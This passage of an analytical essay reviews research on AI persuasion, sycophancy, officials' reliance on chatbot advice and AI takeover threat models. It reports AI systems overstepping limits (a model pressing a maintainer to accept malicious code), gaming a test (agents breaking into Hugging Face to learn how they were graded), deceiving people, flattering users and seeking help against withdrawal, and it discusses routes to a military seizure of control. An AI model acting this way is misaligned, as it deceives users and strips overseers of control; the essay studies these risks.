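The extra words mattered because they contained more facts. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and a slowed one made about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 combinations of persuader and study, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, they could detect no difference between AI and human persuaders. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts.

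It is unclear why the number of claims matters so much. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader. People might also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, which would be the most worrying explanation because a long list can also be made for a weak case.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think the partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones. They were therefore less protected than the judge in the courtroom model, who could rely on every result being true.

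Training an AI to be more persuasive can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a configuration combining every method shifted opinions by an estimated 16 points, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

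One plausible reason is that a model under pressure to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones. If so, a developer who rewards a model for changing minds could make it dishonest without meaning to. But a persuasive model doesn't have to be inaccurate. In the contests with debaters, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. Since listeners can't check the claims, accuracy depends mostly on the people who build and deploy the models.

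Personalising messages increased their persuasiveness less than many people had feared. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the evidence as conflicting. Messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were clearly more persuasive in one set of experiments, but personalisation had only a small benefit in the study of 707 issues. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

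This is some comfort, because many fears about AI persuasion involve a machine that can tailor its appeals precisely to each person. But an AI running a minister's office could learn much more than a profile contains, such as which colleague the minister distrusts, which promise is about to fail, and what the minister would accept in exchange for a vote. Binder's broker depends on that sort of information, which these experiments didn't test.

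### Votes, petitions and donations

People who change their answer on a scale don't necessarily change what they do. The study that comes closest to measuring effects on votes is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they had 2,306 Americans chat with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people respectively, according to Scientific American.

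In the United States, support for the candidate the AI argued for rose by two or three points out of 100. The effect was larger among people who had preferred the other side. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to ten points. *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* (News Central TV) reports that roughly one person in 25 in the United States and one in ten in the other two countries reported a new voting intention, although a shift of a few points would usually leave a vote unchanged.

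As in the other experiments, arguments that used facts and evidence were the most persuasive. The researchers had told the models to be truthful, and most of their claims were accurate. In all three countries, however, the models made more false claims when arguing for candidates on the right. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. Telling an official that an adviser has an agenda may therefore offer only limited protection.

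AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask British adults to add their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the larger of two studies, people who talked with the AI about a petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral.

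Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature, although it still raised signing by 16 points. AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but it gained signatures mainly from people who already supported it. In *AI 2027*, the committee and the President already lean towards continuing, so Agent-5's task is more like collecting signatures from supporters than changing opponents' minds. However, approving a dangerous project could end a career, whereas signing a petition carries almost no risk.

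The donation experiment has a similar weakness. For the last of the four studies in the series with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p, more than three times as much. In the first version of the paper, which Clark summarised, the AI's effect was nearly three times the canvassers'.

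Linch objects that the paper overstates this result, since the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound. The objection is fair, because canvassers normally ask for sums that people would miss, often from people who are trying to leave, and an advantage in raising pennies may not carry over to those conditions.

Most of the effects also wore off. The team contacted participants again in September 2026, up to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation study, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later. Lin and colleagues found that the effect faded faster in the United States, where about a third of it was left after a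 month.

### What happened outside the laboratory

Any campaign or intelligence service can buy access to persuasive AI, so we would expect to see some effects by now. Tadepalli looked for them and found very little. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

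This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. It also concerns AI-generated advertisements, whereas the striking laboratory results come from conversations.

A few campaigns did have chatbots converse with voters by text message. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At that reply rate, a campaign that texted 10,000 people would get replies from about 170. If the chatbot then did as well as the AI in the American experiment, where one person in 25 reported a new voting intention, it would change about seven people's minds, compared with 400 if everybody had taken part.

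Covert influence campaigns have mostly done poorly too. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, in 2024, covered five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. Hundreds of fake accounts argued for letting the chip maker Nvidia sell to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

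An operation might do better if it used somebody else's audience or credibility. For example, a foreign government could fund a respectable-looking research centre and use AI to write its reports. Journalists and officials might read them because of the centre's reputation, just as the politician in Rushing's example took a fabricated think-tank report seriously.

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) distinguishes how AI helps the people who run influence campaigns from how it affects their audiences. AI lets these people produce more and better material. Iranian propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to mass-produce articles. DiResta leaves open whether any of this changes public opinion.

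One experiment found a large effect in an ordinary online setting. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o write comments on the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The AI's accounts changed more minds than about 98% of human users, according to Linch. When OpenAI paid people to rate similar arguments by the same model, it reached only about the 78th percentile. The AI lied freely on Reddit, posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Linch thinks the deception makes this unethical study more realistic, because an AI trying to take power would also lie. But people who post on that forum have asked strangers to argue with them and promised to listen, so the result may not apply to voters who receive an unexpected text message.

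### Why so little of the effect shows

The simplest explanation is that attention is scarce. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting people to listen is much harder. Researchers pay participants to read long messages full of facts. Huxiu, summarising an article in *Science*, reports that when researchers invited 8,000 people to discuss politics with an AI, only 73 were willing. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for these experiments probably don't hold their views very strongly.

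Cost estimates fit this explanation. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter it wins over, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people. An AI can hold a conversation for almost nothing, so the cost should have fallen much further if conversation were the expensive part.

Competing messages probably also make AI less persuasive outside experiments. In most experiments, one persuader argues for one position and nobody argues back. Voters hear from the other party, their families and the news, and they can stop listening to any of them, as Vargiu and Nai point out. If both parties used equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out. Such competition would limit the influence of an AI that worked for one side, but would do less to limit a company whose models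 advised both.

It is harder to know how much distrust contributes. Tadepalli argues that participants treat the AI as a reliable source by default, while few people would trust an unknown account on social media. That is probably right about unknown accounts, but people don't seem to discount an argument merely because a machine wrote it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may distrust the unfamiliar account rather than the AI, in which case distrust would not hinder an assistant they already use every day.

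Slow adoption could account for some of the gap. Only a few campaigns tried chatbots in 2026, and most known spending went to advertisements, so the method that works best in the laboratory has hardly been tested in elections. This explanation will be less convincing if campaigns use chatbots widely and still achieve little.

The last explanation, and the hardest to rule out, is poor measurement. A method that changed seven minds in 10,000 would not show up in any poll. OpenAI can report only the covert campaigns it discovers, and it may be least likely to discover the most skilful ones. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. Published experiments lag behind the latest models, and ethical rules stop researchers from testing the nastier methods.

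In October 2026, Linch put AI persuasion "somewhere between the median human level and median professional human level". The professional level is that of salespeople making sales or diplomats negotiating. The experiments point to the upper end of that range or above it, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to achieve outside them, and is moderately uncertain about the estimate.

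That is a reasonable average over very different skills, since Linch counts mass persuasion, deception, building relationships and inventing new ideologies as persuasion. AI can be better than professionals at arguing in text and much worse than them at getting a stranger to start reading. In a capability explosion, the average matters less than whether AI is good at what advisers do.

### From paid volunteers to ministers

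An official who relies on an AI asks it questions all day and reads the answers. The experiments are unrealistic for voters partly because they involve willing listeners who trust the source, but those conditions are more realistic for ministers and chief executives. The failure of campaign chatbots is therefore little reassurance about an AI that a minister's office already uses. These experiments did not measure how much officials now rely on AI advice.

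In other ways the experiments are a poor guide to how officials would respond. The participants were members of the public who had one short conversation with a stranger about an issue they didn't have to decide. Officials have more knowledge, more at stake and colleagues who will argue back. In the contests with human persuaders, the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). But 5.4 points is still a large lead, and even a well-informed official knows little about many of the questions that AI development raises.

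Lack of time might protect officials. The AI beat debaters by writing at great length, but only tied with them when it was slowed. A minister who insists on a one-page briefing gets something closer to the slowed AI. An adviser as good as a coached champion debater would still be formidable, and it could serve the whole government at once. The one-page limit also gives the AI more control over what to leave out, as described earlier, which a study of open argument cannot measure.

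Relationships could work for or against the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people one knows can be unusually effective, so an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might not be more persuasive than a chief of staff whom the politician has trusted for twenty years. But after months of good advice, the politician would know the AI well too. Research on longer contact with AI has only begun, and it is more about companionship than policy. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies in which people who kept using AI systems sought the systems' company more, even though they enjoyed it less. If officials behaved the same way, they might keep consulting an AI after they had stopped liking it.

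At least one AI system has made a real attempt to talk somebody with authority into a harmful decision. According to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a model working on a cybersecurity challenge in the summer of 2026 went beyond its instructions and, among other things, tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer's position was a little like that of an overseer in a capability explosion, because the model needed the maintainer's approval. A single incident can't show how often such attempts would succeed.

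Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Further conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might get used to the AI's arguments and discount them. The fading also protects officials less than it protects voters. Someone who talks to an AI in March has until a November election to drift back to their old opinion. Committee members, such as those who made the 6–4 decision in *AI 2027*, have to stay persuaded only until they vote, which may be the same afternoon.

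## How much do officials and firms already rely on AI advice?

An AI that argues well may still have no influence if nobody with authority asks for its view. Officials in several countries now use AI systems to improve speeches, summarise bills and write intelligence reports, and at least two heads of government have consulted chatbots about political questions. How far the answers changed what they did is much harder to find out. Most of the public record consists of interviews, leaks and embarrassing errors. It probably exaggerates carelessness, because officials who check a chatbot's work don't make the news, and it probably misses a lot of routine use.

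There are many more known cases of officials asking an AI to shorten a report than of officials asking it what to do. Asking what to do gives the AI a direct role in the decision, whereas asking for a shorter report leaves the decision to the official, at least in principle.

### Drafts and summaries

In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Cody Rushing writes that large fractions of legislators' staff use AI assistants to summarise bills, spot contradictions and prepare for debates, though he gives no number. Either Rob Ashton or his staff used ChatGPT to help answer constituents' questions on Reddit, even though he ran for the leadership of Canada's New Democratic Party on a promise to protect workers from AI. The US government is hiring about 1,000 specialists for a "Tech Force", partly to speed up the adoption of AI in its agencies.

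Some of this use is trivial. In November 2026 an aide asked ChatGPT for feedback on a speech that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was about to give to Welsh Labour. The government said it used none of the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*. Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, apologised after giving a major speech containing a quotation that ChatGPT had invented and attributed to a real journalist, according to the OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025). No policy depended on the quotation.

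According to CNN, a similar error appeared in an intelligence report that the US military received in 2026. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. House Judiciary Democrats (2026) cite the story in a letter to President Trump and add that an interception could easily have led to war with China. The Democrats oppose Trump and had reason to choose alarming examples, but their account of the incident comes from CNN.

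An analyst in this story asked an AI about a cargo, and the answer was passed up to people who thought the intelligence work had been done by humans. No commander had asked an AI for advice. In the same way, police officers in Birmingham passed on a claim that Copilot had invented. A count of the leaders who consult chatbots would therefore understate how much leaders depend on them, and the leaders themselves might not know that they do.

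### Asking about the decision itself

Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told a business newspaper in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and its French rival LeChat, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". Jacobs, in *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots*, reports that critics from across Swedish politics objected. But the use Kristersson described was fairly cautious. He said he asked what other countries had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite, so he was at least trying to avoid hearing only what he wanted to hear.

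*Time*, relying on unnamed officials, reported that President Trump spent hours in the Oval Office with Elon Musk in December 2025, asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, about his presidency and legacy. Trump, who was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats at the time, asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month, people celebrated in the streets, and Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious". Goddard (2026) reproduces the account in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*.

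The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that nobody has shown that the conversation caused the operation. Trump was already using force against Venezuela, and a president planning such a raid would have had many other advisers. Afterward, Grok's prediction came true and the president's opinion of it rose, which is how Rushing expects an AI adviser to earn trust. But the prediction was easy, because many people will celebrate the fall of almost any unpopular ruler, and any diplomat who knew the country could have made it. Its success was poor evidence that Grok would be right about something harder, such as who would govern Venezuela next.

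Musk, who owns the chatbot, was in the room, which raises a separate worry. House Judiciary Democrats note that he had Grok adjusted when he disliked its answers, and that after one adjustment, in July 2025, it began praising Hitler. That was easy to notice, but a small change in how Grok described a foreign leader or one of Musk's competitors would have been much harder to spot. There is no evidence of such a change in this case, but a president who relies on a private company's chatbot has to trust the company's owner not to make one.

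Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders decide in crises, fears that the main source of distortion will be the leader's own views. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may hand leaders back their assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Human aides flatter presidents too, but a president can see that an aide wants a promotion, whereas a chatbot appears to have no motive for flattery.

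When a journalist asked the computer scientist Joanna Bryson whether an outsider could tell if a president was still in control or merely endorsing a machine's conclusions, she answered that there is no simple way to monitor for good use. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues that powerful people need a network around them that holds them to account, whatever tools they use. She also warns that when a chatbot cites a source, there is no reason to think its answer came from there. Readers can still check whether the source agrees with the answer, but only if they have time.

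Two Democratic congressmen, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, have tried to make such checking possible at the White House. They argue that the law requires Trump to preserve his questions to chatbots, and the answers, as presidential records, and in October 2026 they asked for a private briefing on how he uses AI. A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps every record the law requires. Even complete records would be more useful to historians than to anyone trying to prevent a mistake. The public learned about the Grok conversation roughly ten months after it happened and nine months after the raid.

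### The armed forces

The US defence department has adopted AI more openly than any other part of the government. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff can use commercial AI models, at first only Google's Gemini. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told every member of the department to start using it at once. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day," he wrote in a memo quoted by Fortune (2026). In January he announced that the department would add Grok to the platform and promised leading models on every classified and unclassified network, as WYSU's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reported. A senior Army general has said that he and "Chat" have become "really close lately", according to Rushing.

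Delivery has lagged behind the announcements. DefenseScoop reported that staff could use approved versions of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil from the end of August, more than seven months after Hegseth's speech. These versions may handle sensitive but not secret material, and Breaking Defense (2026) describes clearance for secret data as a much higher hurdle. In a separate effort that began in May, the department signed deals with technology companies to put their models on classified networks. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), one stated purpose was to "augment warfighter decision-making".

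It is less clear what the chatbots on the ordinary platform are for. The department said staff could use its version of ChatGPT for planning. When asked whether this included intelligence analysis, targeting or decisions to use force, an official replied only that the tools were certified to handle a certain level of sensitive data, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. The department may have stricter internal rules, but in public it has been much clearer about wanting people to use AI than about the limits on that use.

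Commanders have relied on AI most heavily to choose targets, using a specialised system called Maven. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that about 20 people in one American corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets quickly. People still approved the strikes, but a commander with only minutes and a hundredth of the staff can't examine each recommendation as the old cell could. Bloomberg has reported that overreliance on AI contributed to an American strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children.

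### What companies disclose

Companies are under less pressure than public officials to explain how they use AI advice. No public-records law covers a chief executive's conversations with a chatbot, and a company that sells AI has a commercial reason to publicize only the successful uses. AI companies have published far more about the code and research their models produce than about whether their leaders consult the models on strategy.

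The research figures imply some reliance on AI judgement. To do about a quarter of Anthropic's research work with little supervision, Claude must make many small choices that researchers used to make themselves, such as which bug to chase or which result to check again. Advising managers on how to handle the government, as Agent-3 does in *AI 2027*, is a much larger role.

Outsiders know less about what the head of any AI company asks the company's unreleased models than about what the Swedish prime minister asks ChatGPT. This is a serious gap, because company leaders would make many of the decisions in a capability explosion.

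### When the machine is wrong

People can use an AI without believing what it tells them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Lauren Kahn and her colleagues measured both in future army officers.

The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each picture. After they answered, an adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, usually offered its own identification, and they could change their answers. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of about the same age from nine countries, who had done the same task in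 2022. They measured the two faults using only rounds with AI advice in which people could see enough to work out the right answer.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all these trials) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice (share of all these trials) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

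The last row covers only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for differences between the groups such as age, sex and skill at the task. By that measure the cadets were less than half as likely to be misled. They also responded sensibly to information about the adviser's reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the result, though they can't prove it.

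Skill might be a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The adjustment for skill should correct for most of this, but it is based on only five practice pictures.

In both groups, people were far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that officers will do whatever a computer tells them. Rejecting good advice can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

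However, the experiment probably makes people look more independent than they would be at work. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer using Maven starts from what the system has found. The cadets could also see the answer for themselves, but a minister can't see whether a new model is safe. And the adviser had no track record. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make significantly more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If people stop checking tools that prove reliable, the cadets' 8% would rise as the advice improved.

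The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that doctors make similar errors when AI helps them with diagnosis, and that the size of the problem seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Ministers and generals are accountable for their decisions, which should make them more careful, but they can also defend a bad decision by pointing out that the best available system recommended it.

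### Advisers that agree with their users

Sycophancy is a different danger, since it strengthens whatever view the user already holds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

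They then ran two experiments on how this affects people. In the first, 804 participants read about a quarrel and an AI's response to it, and imagined themselves as the person asking. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to a model that flattered about as much as commercial ones do, and the rest to one that did not flatter. People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the first experiment, at 62% and 28%. In both experiments, people trusted the flattering model more, thought its answers were better, and were more willing to use it again.

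That seems to support Yarhi-Milo's warning, but a larger experiment suggests otherwise. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 types, such as how to invest, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they leaned. Some then decided alone, some after talking to an ordinary AI, and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

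The ordinary AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet users who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than people with opposite leanings who decided alone. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked beforehand, 82% had predicted that the AI would drive people apart. The extra-sycophantic version cancelled most of the benefit, but it did not measurably push people further apart than having no AI.

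The experiments can be reconciled because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a frank one, so they could show that frankness is better but not that a flattering AI is worse than no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering AI with no AI. They suggest that people expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the facts that come with it, much as the judge in the courtroom model allows for the prosecutor's motives. Two findings fit this account. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did, and participants liked the extra-sycophantic model less and were somewhat less keen to use it again.

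The type of decision probably matters too. Someone choosing investments wants to get the decision right, while someone describing a quarrel also hopes to hear that they were in the right. Leaders face both situations. A minister asking for a forecast of energy prices is in the same position as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* would rather not learn in November that its October vote was wrong. It is much closer to the people who had quarrelled, as is a president asking a chatbot about his legacy.

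In Conlon and Schwardmann's account, people correct for the amount of slant they are used to, so any slant beyond that still influences them. This limit on discounting matters more for a misaligned AI than for an ordinary sycophantic one, because a misaligned AI could stay fairly balanced for months and then slant its answers on one important question. The study's participants had no long history with the chatbot, so nobody knows how large this effect would be.

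### Attachment to a model

People who use a model for long enough may resist losing it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were used to, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and some described the change as the loss of a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April because it made the model flatter users too much.

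Attachment wasn't the only reason for the protests, since plenty of people thought GPT-4o suited their work better. OpenAI also gave up little by reversing the decision. A company with good evidence that a model was dangerous would have a much stronger reason to keep it withdrawn. Still, the episode shows how attachment could affect the decision to withdraw a model even if no executive felt any, because the company listened to customers who did. The model did not have to ask anyone for help, although models in 2026 tests and incidents have tried to persuade people to help them. If the disappointed customers had included a defence ministry at war, the pressure would have been far greater.

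### How close is this to the scenarios?

No current evidence shows officials relying on AI nearly as much as in *AI 2027*, where most of official Washington depends on one AI in December 2027. Kristersson asked two chatbots for second opinions, and the Pentagon offers its staff models from three companies. The Pentagon's platform leaves out Claude, after Hegseth complained in January about models that "won't allow you to fight wars", meaning Anthropic's. A government that can drop one of the best AI suppliers does not yet depend on any single one. But the dispute suggests that officials may favour whichever supplier restricts them least, which is worrying because an AI that refuses some orders is one of the few protections against a coup.

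Advice from several competing models is also less independent than advice from several people. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, and the average model was about as sycophantic as the one they had used. A leader who put the same question to three chatbots might therefore hear all three repeat his own opinion. Competition would protect better against a lie that served only one company, because the other companies would have no reason to make their models repeat it.

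Human review catches some errors in time, though the known cases include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. Officials found the error about the Chinese ship before anyone acted on it. But the invented quotation in Busch's speech was discovered only after she had given it, and the error in Birmingham was also discovered too late.

AI use is clearly rising, at least in the American armed forces. Their main platform went from one general-purpose model to three in about nine months, and they are now putting others on classified networks. A decline in scrutiny is harder to show, because nobody seems to have tracked how often officials check AI output over time. The reasons to expect less checking come from older research on reliable automation and from the pace of work in the Iran war. Legislators have begun asking for the records.

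Current reliance on AI advice most closely resembles June 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, when OpenBrain's managers first turn to Agent-3. Trump's verdict on Grok would fit that stage of the scenario. Today's officials could do without their chatbots, just as the managers could still have done without Agent-3 that summer.

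## Would a faster and more complete seizure of control be more plausible?

An AI that officials trusted could go on advising them for years, or it could use the powers they had given it to take control outright. A rapid seizure is a fast and largely complete takeover, either by force or by command of key systems such as weapons and power plants. The AI would not need anyone's approval during the seizure itself, and people might be unable to reverse it.

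Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported in September that researchers increasingly find it plausible that an AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. Defeating an army would be much harder, though, and most of the disagreement is about whether such an AI could do it.

### From one company to the armed forces

Ajeya Cotra investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how a test was grading them. In a passage quoted by Platformer, she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She means that the agents already showed much of the behaviour that a takeover would require, not that a takeover is more than 50% likely. They acted in large numbers, cooperated and deceived people. She thinks that after another jump of that size, agents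 might try very hard to keep running inside their company without permission.

In Cotra's account, an AI company's agents would first gain control of the company. As it hands them more work, they could come to run its operations and the development of its future models. Governments and armed forces would meanwhile come to depend on those models, and the agents could then seize what she calls hard power.

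Dependence on AI would grow mainly out of self-defence. Cotra compares it to the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can now find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to repair them in time. Auditors may need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and eventually every army would need it to protect against the AI-run armies of other countries. Each of these steps would be hard to refuse, because the threat would exist whether or not a government bought the defence.

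Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, described a blunter version to 80,000 Hours, which hosts a podcast about global risks. In it, the United States and China each build a vast army of autonomous robots to compete with the other. Both governments are satisfied with their armies, but then the robots take over. Greenblatt calls this a "sudden robot coup" and says it doesn't require very superhuman abilities, since people would already have given the AIs weapons.

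Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* makes the related argument that even AIs no more capable than people could be dangerous if they outnumbered people, had more resources and worked together. OpenAI's computers could do the work of an estimated 20 million researchers, compared with a little over two million troops in the US military. But these AIs would have no bodies, so a fast seizure of control would depend heavily on robots, or on soldiers who take orders from an AI.

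### The army that exists today

Jake Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that going from control of computers to physical force is much harder than such scenarios suggest. Steckler once commanded a US Army company and was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

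He sets out what would have to be true for a military takeover. The AI would have to want one, it would have to be able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to give it the power. It would also need some combination of three approaches:

- It could take over weapons that the armed forces already have, most likely drones and other systems that they had handed to AI.
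- It could build its own weapons, in automated factories or with the help of people it had persuaded.
- It could get the armed forces not to fight, by threatening or winning over leaders who then order their troops to stand down.

Taking over existing weapons would be very difficult today. American forces are spread over roughly 750 bases in about 80 countries and territories abroad. They have thousands of aircraft and tanks and millions of small arms, most of which are under guard, offline and useless without a person to operate them. Even the drones the military calls "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and run narrow software instead of general-purpose models, and someone has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

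The armed forces would therefore have to replace much of this equipment before an AI could seize control, and they do so slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The system that controlled American nuclear weapons used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, until 2019. Steckler expects culture, money, politics and bureaucracy to slow the adoption of AI in the same way, and people would become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

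*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an older academic paper, supports him. It argues that commercial AI succeeds because it works inside helpful institutions, which war may not provide. Military planners have hoped for ambitious automation since the Cold War, but the complexity and uncertainty of conflict have tended to frustrate those hopes.

Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any single obstacle, but thinks the "compounding unlikelihood" of overcoming them all makes the worst outcomes improbable. The probabilities of steps that must all succeed do multiply in this way, but an AI with alternative approaches needs only one of them to work. If each of the three had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. They would not really be independent, since generals who refused to trust AI would block more than one approach,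 and a failed attempt would put everybody on guard, so the total would be closer to 10%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a long list of obstacles doesn't by itself make a takeover very unlikely.

### Would armies stay slow?

The best reply to Steckler is that competition could make armed forces move much faster than they usually do. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that war pressures armed forces to remove people from decisions even if they don't want to. He fears a "battlefield singularity", when war becomes too fast and complex for people to follow.

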